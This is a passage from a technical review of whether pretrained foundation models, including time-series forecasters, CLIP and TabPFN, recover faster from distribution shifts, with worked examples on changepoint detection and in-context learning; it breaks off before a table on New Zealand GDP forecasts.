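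Yao and colleagues' findings about particular designs also support Dai and colleagues. The 2024 versions of Moirai and Chronos did better than plain transformers on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data, where the plain transformer overtook Moirai as the models grew.

Later work has strengthened the case for transfer. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes five models with between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters. They were trained only on measurements from the computer systems of Datadog, a monitoring company, and on artificial series, many with abrupt changes. The training data included no retail, weather or financial data sets, yet the three largest models ranked above all other foundation models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks that covers those fields. The largest had an average rank of 20.3, against 23.5 for Chronos-2.

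The team tuned the training recipe on GIFT-Eval's validation data, so that benchmark was not a completely independent test. The same three models led on TIME, a benchmark of 50 recent data sets that earlier models are unlikely to have trained on. Larger models generally did better, although on TIME the model with 313 million parameters slightly outranked the one with a billion.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing useful transfers between domains, but it fits part of the generic filter hypothesis. Khwaja and colleagues searched for the best mixture of pretraining data, and the mixture they found excluded public data sets from other fields and gave more than half the weight to artificial series. The models may well be transferring common shapes, such as trends, cycles and jumps, with little knowledge of any field. Dai and colleagues dismiss these as a lowest common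 denominator, but the shapes were enough to beat models whose pretraining included real data from many fields.

The kind of training data may also matter more than the size of the model. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) matched the leading models with a standard design, and gained more from enriching the pretraining data than from enlarging the model. Yao and colleagues found that model size mattered more than the amount of data. Both findings can be true if the variety of the data matters more than the amount, as the linear theory would suggest.

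All these results are average errors on benchmarks. They may be too favourable if a model's training data overlapped with the test data, a problem that *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines. Forecasting an unfamiliar data set also differs from adapting to a shock. A model may accurately forecast demand on an electricity grid that was not in its training data, but still adjust slowly when that demand collapses.

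### Other critics, and what each side concedes

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, make a milder version of the same case. They accept that foundation models largely work for language and images, but argue that time series are too diverse to suit them as well. In their experiments, zero-shot performance depended heavily on which domains the model had trained on. Fine-tuned foundation models did not consistently beat small dedicated models by enough to justify their extra parameters and memory, though they may sometimes have been more accurate.

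Some researchers who are not hostile to these models also see limits to comparing them with language models. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, calls the analogy direct but says forecasting is harder because series differ in scale, sampling frequency, seasonal pattern and stability. *Rethinking Evaluation* points out that language models can take on new kinds of task, whereas time series foundation models only extend the same task to new series.

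Khwaja and colleagues, who developed Toto 2.0, concede that classical methods still behave more predictably on data unlike anything in training, and they list regime shifts among the places where foundation models fall short. They also describe their company's measurements as "a distinct data modality", which loses information when a model treats it as generic time series. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about time series in general.

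Dai and colleagues concede that foundation models are the best tool for a cold start, when a series has little or no history. But they argue that most important industrial forecasting has a long history to draw on, and that in those cases a small model trained on the specific series "almost always outperforms" a zero-shot one. Their only source for this claim is a Reddit discussion. Published results, including those of *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, are more mixed. The zero-shot model in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) matched or beat models trained on the individual data sets of GIFT-Eval.

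The cold-start concession is larger than it looks, because a shock leaves even a shop with a long history little data from the new regime. Suppose the shop refits a small model thirty days into a lockdown. If it uses the last 300 days, 90% of the data still come from before the lockdown. If it uses only the last thirty, it has about as little data as a new shop. Some of the old records remain useful, since Saturdays may still be busier than Tuesdays, so this is not quite a cold start, but it is the situation for which Dai and colleagues recommend a pretrained model.

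Dai and colleagues also exempt large models of a single field from their criticism, because the series within one field do share laws. The epidemic forecasts described earlier fit this distinction, since Mantis did well where general models did poorly. Dai and colleagues admit that a small model fitted to a short recent window can mistake noise for a pattern, and they suggest steadying it by starting from the prior of a large single-field model and updating that with the newest data. Supporters of pretraining expect the same mechanism to speed recovery, though here the pretraining covers only one field.

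## The case that it depends on the kind of shift

Dai and colleagues judge pretraining by how much the training series have in common, whereas Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, focus on why a model fails. They hold that pretraining helps when a model must extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the task's data, but not when that data taught the model a misleading cue.

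Cohen-Wang and colleagues began by comparing 78 image-recognition models trained only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 55 that were pretrained before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. They tested the models on newer photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2) and on drawings of them (ImageNet Sketch). Some of the pretrained models did far better than expected on the drawings. On the newer photographs, no pretrained model beat expectations by more than 1.8 percentage points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

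Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on shifted data rises so regularly with accuracy on ordinary data that we can predict one from the other. A model's expected accuracy on shifted data is this prediction, and its effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds the prediction. For example, if models that score 75% on photographs usually score 25% on drawings, a pretrained model that scores 75% on photographs and 40% on drawings has an effective robustness of 15 points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not measure recovery time.

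### Why the starting point matters only in new directions

Their theory uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a hospital model might score tissue slides using three inputs: cell density, the presence of an ink mark, and colour cast. A positive score means a tumour. Doctors tended to mark suspicious slides, so ink goes with tumours in the old data. The old scanner produced no colour cast, so the third input is zero on every old slide.

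Training starts from some initial weights w and improves them in small steps. Write x for a slide's inputs and y for its label, 1 for a tumour and −1 for healthy tissue. Each step adds

η · Σ y·x / (1 + exp(y·w·x))

to the weights, where η is the step size and the sum runs over all slides. Every slide therefore pushes the weights by some multiple of its own inputs. Since the colour cast is always zero, no slide ever changes its weight. The other two weights end up at the same values from any start, because the training loss has only one minimum in the directions that the data cover. (This assumes that a minimum exists, which fails if some weights separate the two classes perfectly.) In general,

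final weights = w* + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all training inputs,

where w* depends only on the task's data. Pretraining supplies the initial weights, so it can affect only the second term.

Suppose training gives cell density a weight of 2 and ink a weight of 3, and a positive score means tumour. An unmarked tumour slide with a density of 0.5 correctly scores 1. Now the hospital buys a scanner that gives this slide a colour cast of −2. If the colour weight started at a random 0.8, the score falls to −0.6 and the model misses the tumour. If pretraining had set that weight to 0, the score stays at 1. But a healthy slide with a density of −1 that somebody has marked with ink scores −2 + 3 = 1, a false alarm, whatever the initial weights were.

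The theorem shows where pretraining can make a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is beneficial. A model trained from scratch with all weights initialized to zero would also ignore the colour cast, and a pretrained model with a large colour weight would do worse than either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real example of such harm from earlier work, in which a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, stayed sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

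The theorem also assumes that training runs to convergence. If training stops early, the starting point still affects the model in every direction. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a real network only lightly, it kept some effective robustness to a misleading cue, but its accuracy was lower on both ordinary and shifted images. The theorem also treats the features used by the final layer as fixed, whereas pretraining shapes those features in a deep network, so whether the result carries over needs to be tested by experiment.

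### Altered photographs and real ones

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if the old data could reasonably have contained every new input, and out-of-support otherwise. They built two shifts of each type by altering ImageNet. They trained a vision transformer from scratch as a baseline, then fine-tuned two pretrained versions of the same architecture. One of these was CLIP, which was pretrained to match images with captions.

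| Shift | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | Half have a colour tied to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies (in-support) | 500 classes are common, 500 are rare | The reverse | Close to zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | No tint | Random colour | Substantial |
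| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

Real shifts usually mix in-support and out-of-support images. To separate them, the team trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the images of a shifted test set, and used its output to estimate how likely each image was to appear in each set. They counted an image as out-of-support if it was more than five times as likely in the shifted set as in ImageNet. Pretraining helped much more with the out-of-support images, both on drawings and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The gap remained after the team reweighted the images so that both groups were equally hard for models trained from scratch.

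This evidence is weaker than that from the synthetic tests. Only 162 of the 50,889 drawings and 588 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R counted as in-support. The classifier also put 8,080 of the 10,000 newer photographs in the out-of-support group, though they look similar to the in-support ones to a person, and pretraining helped very little on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these photographs are harder to classify rather than less familiar. If so, a difference that a classifier can detect is weak evidence that the difference causes models to fail.

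Some shifts involve both problems. In one satellite image dataset, models trained on images from 2002 to 2012 were tested on images from 2016 and 2017, and they also did badly on regions with few training images. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining the last layer on data balanced by region. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

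### Sixty-four photographs against a whole collection

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data does not need to be large or varied, only free of misleading cues. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training models to tell blond hair from other hair. In the collection, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use sex as a shortcut. Relying on this shortcut lowers the model's accuracy on the worst of the four groups defined by sex and hair color, usually blond men.

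Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. The team then took 32 photographs of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so that age, hairstyle and everything else appeared equally often with both hair colours. Fine-tuning on these 64 images produced a model with high overall accuracy and high effective robustness on the worst group. Although the images included no men, the model also did better on men than models trained from scratch on the edited images. Those models avoided the shortcut too, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images.

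This is the study's most hopeful finding for someone facing a shock, because the few data from after a change no longer carry the old cue, and a pretrained model seems to need fewer of them. It is also the closest the study comes to measuring speed of recovery, since it counts the examples a model needs. But unlike a designed data set, the shop's first week under pandemic rules may contain a misleading cue of its own, such as rain that happens to fall on the three busiest days.

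### How the rule has held up

Later work supports the warning about biased data better than the promise about extrapolation.

Much of the apparent extrapolation by large pretrained models comes from having already trained on similar data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images, after removing drawings, paintings and other renditions as thoroughly as they could. The model trained only on natural images recognised 17.8% of renditions. Replacing 13 million of its training images with renditions raised that figure to 40.8%, with almost the same accuracy on natural images. Unlike ImageNet-trained models, CLIP models are normally trained on data that includes renditions. Some learning did transfer from natural images to renditions, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer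 renditions to reach a given accuracy.

Having similar images in the pretraining data is not enough either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a pretrained model's representation of each test image matched that of the correct label before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned on several types of image and tested on a type left out. The best single method scored 84.7% where the initial match had been good and 57.1% where it had been poor. On poorly matched pictures from wildlife cameras it scored 19.9%. A model that had also trained on pictures from the test locations reached 83.2%, so the pictures were learnable, but pretraining had prepared the model badly for them. The team set the cutoff between good and poor matches where accuracy began to climb, which widens the gap somewhat.

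Recent theoretical results also support this view. The guarantees in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) hold only for tasks within the range of the pretraining tasks. Widening that range has a drawback, according to a proof by Azizian and Hasan described in a review, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026). Choosing pretraining tasks for greater robustness increases the number of examples needed for a new task. In the earlier formula for excess error, widening the range would be like adding patterns, which lowers b but raises k.

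For *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models and found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy under every kind of shift, including misleading cues. For ResNet-50, a standard network, average accuracy on the controlled data sets rose from 60.1% to 82.6%. These figures measure accuracy under a shift, not how much accuracy the shift took away. The training sets held between 49 and 1,600 images, so pretraining would have helped a good deal even without a shift. The results therefore conflict less with the warning about biased data than they seem to, and misleading cues remained the hardest kind of shift.

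However, they left 1% of counterexamples in the biased training data, and pretrained models can make good use of a few of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that pretraining began to help when they tied the tint to the class in 90% of images instead of half. They suggest that the rare counterexamples are almost like new inputs, so generalising from them is a kind of extrapolation.

Pretraining offers little protection when models are trained on biased data in the ordinary way. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) gave an early demonstration using CLIP on the CelebA dataset. Used zero-shot, CLIP scored 81.9% on average and 74.0% on the worst group. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's features with the biased data scored 94.7% on average but only 11.9% on the worst group. Another training method used the same features and brought the worst-group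 score close to the best published results, which shows that the features still contained the necessary information.

Language models show a similar weakness. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) raised the share of training examples with a misleading cue from 10% to 90%, and performance often fell. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the problem to fine-tuning updates, which cannot separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it.

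Zero-shot use avoids the biases in the task's data. Jeon and colleagues found that zero-shot models did better than most fine-tuned ones when the training data contained misleading cues, but worse than most of them under other shifts. Pretraining also has its own biases, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) likewise distinguishes from those in the task's data. Zhang and Ré found that zero-shot CLIP classified photographs of land birds and water birds with 92.2% accuracy on average, but 36.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns from realistic questions, and even the best model often answered incorrectly because of them.

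Researchers disagree about how serious these inherited biases are. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues than simple linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better. On CounterAnimals, a benchmark of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds, CLIP was less accurate when the background was unusual, which seemed to show that it relies on the background. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that isolating the animal left this gap almost unchanged for some CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the gap to viewpoint, size and easily confused species.

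### A new scanner and a reversed predictor

Under the rule, pretrained models should adapt better when a hospital starts using a new scanner. The tumours themselves look the same under the microscope, but the images differ in colour and sharpness from any in the hospital's records. Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, comes close to this case. Jeon and colleagues found that pretraining on everyday photographs raised accuracy at a new hospital from 76.8% to 91.3% for a vision transformer and from 75.9% to 86.8% for ResNet-50. The smaller ResNet-18 gained only 1.5 points. Part of these gains may come from greater general skill rather than better adaptation, but this can't be checked because the figures don't include accuracy at the old hospitals.

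The models still needed data from the task. Zero-shot CLIP scored 50.0% on the same images, no better than chance, and GPT-4o reached at most 58.1%.

A pandemic can instead reverse a relation that a model relies on. Suppose the shop's model has learned that the day's takings fall by 0.5 for each car fewer on the road. On a day with 400 fewer cars than usual, it forecasts takings 200 below normal. In lockdown the roads are quiet because commuters are at home, but they now shop locally, so takings are 200 above normal and the forecast is 400 too low. The old records already include quiet roads on public holidays, so a pretrained model fine-tuned on those records should at first make the same mistake as one trained from scratch. The pretrained model can do better only afterwards, if it needs fewer days of lockdown data to unlearn the old relation.

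The reversal is only loosely a case of biased data. In the tint experiment, the object's shape still identified its class, so a model that ignored the tint would have been unaffected. The shop's records had no such bias, because quiet roads really did mean few customers. Cleaning the old data would not have revealed that this was about to change. The reversal is an example of concept shift, and the remedy is data from after the change.

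Some parts of a shock involve neither unfamiliar inputs nor misleading cues. A closure order may appear in none of the model's inputs, outcomes may become noisier, or a larger share of cases may be hard, as seems to have happened with the newer ImageNet photographs.

The theory also does not cover a zero-shot forecaster, which has no weight for road traffic fitted to the shop's records. It can still pick up the old relation from the history in its context.

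## Whether a model with fixed weights can adapt from its context

To recover from a shock, a zero-shot forecaster has to infer from its input alone that something has changed, and when, so that it can discount the older data. Statisticians developed an ideal method for this before foundation models existed, and it provides a benchmark for what a network with fixed weights can achieve.

### Averaging over possible change points

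If the shop knew the date of the change, it could fit a model to only the data since then. Without the date, the ideal forecaster keeps a probability for each possible change point, fits a separate model to the data after each one, and averages the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) shows how to do this exactly, one observation at a time, when the regimes before and after a change are independent.

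Their algorithm tracks the run length r, the number of observations since the last change. Its forecast is

P(next value) = Σ P(next value | r) · P(r),

where the sum covers every possible run length and each term uses only the data from that run. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero because of a new change. Run lengths that predicted the latest observation well gain probability. The chance of a drop to zero is the hazard rate, which the user has to choose in advance. For daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, Adams and MacKay assumed that volatility changed once every 250 trading days on average.

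The lower the hazard rate, the more slowly the forecaster reacts to a change. Suppose the shop takes 100 a day on average, with a noise standard deviation of 10, and the average jumps to 120. Each day's takings then add evidence of a jump, measured in nats as the natural logarithm of how much more likely those takings are at the new level than at the old one. A jump of δ noise standard deviations adds δ²/2 nats a day on average, so this one adds 2. If the forecaster gave the change a prior probability of 1 in 100, the log odds against it start at 4.6 nats, and overcoming them takes about three days. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, they start at 9.2 nats, and overcoming them takes about five.

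The table shows the averaged forecast if takings are exactly 120 every day after the jump. For simplicity, the forecaster considers only two possibilities, a jump to 120 just before day 1 and no jump.

| Days observed since the jump | Forecast, prior of 1 in 100 | Forecast, prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.4 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 107.1 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 116.1 | 100.8 |
| 4 | 119.4 | 104.6 |
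| 5 | 119.9 | 113.8 |
| 6 | 120.0 | 118.8 |

The delay is slightly longer when the new level is unknown. If the forecaster expected jumps of around ten standard deviations in either direction, it would need about four observations instead of three, or six instead of five.

A high hazard rate also makes false alarms more likely. With a prior of 1 in 100, a single day with takings of 133 makes a jump look more likely than not, and noise alone produces such a day about once in 2,000 days. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, takings would have to reach 156, which noise alone practically never produces. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) uses the hazard rate to adjust the sensitivity of detection.

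### Where a pretrained network gets its hazard rate

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) found in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a pretrained network acquires an implicit hazard rate from the breaks in its training data, without anyone setting it. They trained transformers and recurrent networks, an older design, on sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one stayed constant within each segment and jumped at hidden points. With their weights then fixed, the best networks of almost every type came close to the exact Bayesian predictor for the kind of sequence they had trained on. The study measured total excess error relative to a predictor that always has the true probability, not time-to-recovery.

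The networks also learned the timing of the breaks. When every training segment had the same length, they could predict each break. This made their predictions worse when the test sequences broke in a different pattern. Networks trained on one pattern and tested on another did about as well as a Bayesian algorithm that wrongly assumed the training pattern. Performance also declined on sequences longer than those in training, which went up to 4,096 observations.

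By this logic, a forecaster pretrained mostly on calm series should react late to a real break, however many series it has trained on. One pretrained on series with many breaks should react quickly but be more likely to treat a single unusual day as a break.

### How a transformer can do the averaging

A transformer can in principle carry out the whole Bayesian calculation in a single pass. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, whose first author also led the work on Mantis, proves this by construction. In its setting, a linear relation between inputs and outcome holds up to an unknown change point, and a different linear relation holds afterwards. The target is the Bayesian average

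ŷ = Σ α_k · m_k,

where m_k is the forecast from a regression on the data after candidate change point k, and α_k is the probability that k is the true one.

The construction relies on the fact that a regression needs only a few totals. With one input x and outcome y, these are the totals of x², xy and y². The total since day 12 is the total up to today minus the total up to day 12, so a network that stores running totals can recover the figures for any candidate by subtraction. Four layers are enough:

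1. In layer 1, an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, gives every observation so far equal weight. This produces running averages. A small feed-forward network multiplies them by the number of observations to get running totals.
2. In layer 2, a separate attention head for each candidate fetches the total up to that point. The network subtracts it from the latest total.
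3. In layers 3 and 4, feed-forward networks fit a regression for each candidate, score how well it explains the data, convert the scores into probabilities and average the forecasts.

With one input, the regression slope for candidate k is Σxy / (Σx² + λσ²), where the sums run over the observations since k. Here σ² is the noise variance and 1/λ is the prior variance of the slope. The λσ² term shrinks the slope towards zero when there are few observations, which keeps the first day or two of data from changing the forecast too much.

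The theorem states that for any tolerance, however small, some transformer of this kind stays within it for all bounded inputs. The number of attention heads depends on the number of candidates, but the number of layers does not. One head is enough if the input includes the change date, but with no information about timing, the construction needs about as many heads as there are observations in the context. The proof shows only that this many heads are sufficient, so a smaller network might work with a different method.

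The proof wrongly assumes that the terms for observations before each candidate break cancel, so its formula scores each candidate only on the observations after it. The terms don't cancel, because each candidate divides the data differently. With 25 observations, the formula would score a break after the 10th on 15 observations and a break after the 20th on 5. This looks easy to fix, because layer 2 already fetches the totals up to each candidate, and the network could use them to score the earlier segment too.

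The theorem also covers only one break and linear relations. More importantly, it shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Transformers trained on sequences with breaks

The same team tested whether training finds such weights. They trained GPT-2-type transformers on regression sequences of 30 input-outcome pairs, with a break at a random point between the 10th and 20th pairs. They then fixed the break at the 12th pair and averaged the error at each step over 5,000 new sequences, so this is one of the few studies that trace recovery directly.

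Some transformers received the exact position of the break in their input in advance, some received it only after the break had happened, some received the range of possible positions, and some received no information about its position.

At the break, the error of the transformer with advance notice rose to about that of a forecast made with no data, because it had stopped using the old relation but had not yet seen the new one. The other versions still applied the old relation, and their errors were almost ten times as large. The version that learned of the break afterwards caught up after one observation, while those without an exact date needed several more. Being told the range made little difference, because the uninformed transformer had already learned it from the training sequences.

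Being ready for a break reduced accuracy here too. Before the break, the transformers without advance notice were less accurate than the one that had it, because their predictions already allowed for a change.

Given only the range, a trained transformer closely tracked the Bayesian average, so it had apparently learned something equivalent to the construction. In a further variant, which the theorem doesn't cover, the weights after the break were almost exactly those before it with the sign flipped. The transformer that received the date learned to flip the sign of the old data and reuse it. The shop whose takings used to fall when the roads were quiet, and now rise, is a similar case. A model pretrained on many such reversals could use the shop's old records to forecast the new regime, instead of having to unlearn them.

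A harder test used sequences of 40 states, each depending on the one before. The rule linking them changed at some point between the 15th and 25th states in training, and at the 17th in the test. The results were similar. The transformer with advance notice recovered fastest, and the uninformed one needed several more steps to recover, again close to the Bayesian average.

These experiments show what a transformer can learn when every training sequence contains a break in the expected range, but not whether Chronos or any other general forecaster has learned it. The team did not compare broad with narrow pretraining or test a break outside the training range, where the learned timing would be wrong. The transformers matched a classical method, the Bayesian average, but could not beat it because it is optimal in this setting. A task-specific model that used the same method with the right assumptions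 would recover just as quickly.

### Adding the date of the change

People often know the date of a change before its effects appear in the data. The team therefore added dates to the input of TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, without retraining it.

One experiment used records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, divided into episodes of 30 observations around a change in government policy. TabPFN received the other episodes as examples, along with the beginning of the episode it had to forecast. At each step it forecast the next three observations. Adding the time to or from the policy change as an input cut the error by about 25%, but only for forecasts made shortly before the change, whose three-step horizon crossed it. The input therefore helped mainly by reducing the error when the change first took effect. Afterwards, the advantage gradually shrank as the version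 without this input adapted to the new regime from recent data.

Every version also received a column stating whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases. The 25% is what the date added on top of that column, and the date might add less without it.

In the second test, the model forecast the next day's value of the federal funds rate, a US interest rate, and of the S&P 500 share index. The added column gave the number of business days to or since the nearest policy announcement by the Federal Reserve. Including it lowered the average error for both series. But the average covers all days, and most had no announcement, so it does not show whether the forecasts improved on announcement days.

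### How varied the pretraining tasks must be

Once a model has found the break, it still has to learn the new regime from a few observations. An early experiment showed how much this depends on the variety of tasks in pretraining. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems with eight inputs and up to 16 examples each, and varied the number of distinct tasks (sets of regression weights) in the training data. The sequences contained no breaks, so the experiment tests only how well a model learns the new regime.

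A transformer pretrained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if no other tasks were possible. It predicted a weighted average over the training tasks, favouring those that best fitted the examples in its context, and did poorly on new tasks. Similarly, a forecaster pretrained on 64 shops would respond to a lockdown by basing its forecast mainly on the training shop that looked most similar.

With more training tasks, the transformer behaved more like ridge regression, which can learn any set of weights. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model more specialised to them, but above it, the extra sequences improved performance on new tasks. Larger models needed more tasks to cross the threshold, so making a model bigger without adding training tasks can make it less adaptable. The exact numbers matter little, since later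 studies found that they vary considerably between settings.

Variety also means including unusual tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied a model that makes the best possible use of its pretraining distribution. They proved that its error in identifying a new task has an upper bound whose leading term is proportional to

ln(1/π) / T,

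where π is the probability density that pretraining gave to the task and T is the number of observations from it. The logarithm plays the same role as the 4.6 or 9.2 nats in the shop example, because a regime that was rare in pretraining takes more evidence to accept.

Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution with the same variance, so they give unusual tasks a higher density. For a task six standard deviations from the centre, ln(1/π) is 18.9 under a normal distribution but 7.7 under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A model pretrained on tasks from the normal distribution therefore needs about two and a half times as many observations as one pretrained on tasks from the Student-t to reach the same value of this leading term. For a task 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, the normal distribution is better, because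 ln(1/π) is 2.0 under it and 2.8 under the Student-t.

Azizian and Hasan's experiments on regression and on series that drift back towards an average showed this pattern. Light tails did best for small shifts and heavy tails for large ones. But heavy tails require more pretraining tasks, and in the regression test their advantage disappeared when tasks were few. (*The Illusion of Replacement* describes this cost as extra examples of the new task, but in the theorem it falls on the number of pretraining tasks.)

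A model also needs more pretraining tasks when the series have long memory. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the process that depends most on its past, even without a shift, but made almost no difference for the process that depends least on it.

### When a longer context helps

The bound implies that enough observations from the new regime will eventually correct the forecast if pretraining gave that regime some probability. Azizian and Hasan show that the error does not shrink to zero if pretraining ruled the regime out. For example, a longer context only makes the transformer pretrained on 64 tasks put more weight on whichever of those tasks fits best.

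Extending the context backwards can slow a model's adaptation to a shock, because the added observations predate it. Suppose a model's pretraining contained only series with constant levels. Its best forecast would be roughly the average of everything in its context. If that context holds 200 days at 100 and then 50 days at 120, the forecast is 104. It does not reach 118 until the context holds 1,800 days at the new level, and every additional day of old history delays it further. A model trained on series with breaks would discount the old days, so the extra history would do little harm.

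Even a context drawn entirely from the new regime may not be enough. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derived the error of a simplified transformer, with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, on regression tasks that differ from those in pretraining. When the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, their formula reduces to

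error = S(1 − q)² + q²·d(S + σ²)/l + σ².

Here S is the part of the outcome's variance that the inputs explain, d is the number of inputs, l is the context length and σ² is the noise variance. The factor q measures how strongly the model scales its forecasts and is close to 1 after pretraining with long contexts.

Noisier data raise the middle term, but a longer context reduces it. A change in the variance of the inputs is more serious. If the variance doubles, q becomes 2, because this simple model learned its scaling in pretraining and does not recalculate it from the context. The first term then equals S however long the context is, so the model does no better than one that ignores its inputs. The four-layer construction would avoid this problem, because it estimates the variance of the inputs from the new data.

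Demir and Doğan propose adjusting the attention temperature, a number that controls how sharply attention concentrates on particular observations. In this example, doubling it brings q back to 1 without changing any trained weights. Adjusting the temperature also improved the answers of two language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, when some of the worked examples in their input were wrong. But the best temperature depends on the shift, so someone has to measure the shift first.

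### Tables with simulated drift

If models learn from their training data to expect change, developers can add simulated changes to that data. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to tables. The ordinary TabPFN trains on artificial tables, each generated by a random network of causes and effects. In the drift-resilient version, a second random network controls how some of the causal links strengthen or weaken over time. Both versions trained on about 31 million tables, so comparing them isolates the effect of simulated drift better than most comparisons do.

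Helli and colleagues tested the models on data from later periods than any in the context. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On eight artificial data sets, the drift-trained model scored 0.844, against 0.749 for the best competitor. On ten real data sets, it scored almost the same as the ordinary TabPFN, 0.822 against 0.820. Its accuracy on the real data improved more, to 73.6% from 71.2% for the ordinary version, and its predicted probabilities were more reliable. On real data from the same periods as the context, it did slightly worse than the ordinary version.

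The test measures how well a model extrapolates gradual drift into a future it has no data from, so it provides little evidence about recovery. The results on real data may be modest because real changes are less regular than simulated ones, as Helli and colleagues suggest, or because the shifts in those data sets were smaller.

The study also tested discarding old data. On the artificial data, CatBoost, a widely used task-specific method based on decision trees, scored 0.684 when it trained on only the latest period, up from 0.613 when it trained on all periods without dates. On the real data, the same restriction lowered its score from 0.794 to 0.752. Old records hurt performance when the relations had changed a great deal, but otherwise they helped.

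In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shift with other ways of enriching artificial training tables. They kept the model and training budget fixed and varied only the tables. Some tables used a basic set of causal mechanisms, while others also combined several kinds of mechanism in one table. The simulated shifts included columns that predicted the outcome well in the examples but only weakly or in the opposite direction in the cases to forecast. The table gives the average ROC AUC on two collections of real data sets.

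| Mechanisms in the training tables | Benchmark | Without simulated shift | With simulated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | TabArena | 0.788 | 0.801 |
| Basic | OpenML-CC18 | 0.741 | 0.781 |
| Basic and combined | TabArena | 0.832 | 0.819 |
| Basic and combined | OpenML-CC18 | 0.831 | 0.806 |

A wider variety of mechanisms improved the model more than simulated shift did. Simulated shift raised scores when the tables were otherwise simple but lowered them when the tables were already varied. These figures do not support Bouadi and colleagues' conclusion that variety and shift contribute independently. The decline may be due to the small budget of 40,000 tables, since each table with a shift replaces one without. The benchmarks also contain no deliberate shift, so they measure how preparing for a shift affects scores in ordinary conditions, but not how much it helps when a shift occurs.

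## What happened in real economic and financial shocks

Researchers can simulate thousands of breaks, each at a known date, but they have only one real pandemic to study, and a quarterly data series covers it with about a dozen observations.

### New Zealand's GDP after the pandemic

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the annual growth rate of New Zealand's GDP from 1999 to 2024, both for the whole economy and for its primary, goods-producing and services industries. The foundation models were TimeGPT, three sizes of Chronos and three sizes of Moirai, all used zero-shot with only the past values of the series as input. They were compared with ARIMA, a classical model fitted automatically to past data, and with a baseline that repeats the last value.

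In their abstract, Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that foundation models lose accuracy during rapid shocks but "recover the forecasting accuracy faster than classical models". They averaged the errors over three periods: the three years before the pandemic, the 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022, and the seven quarters from the start of 2023. They did not measure recovery time. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for the goods-producing industries, which the pandemic made hardest to forecast.

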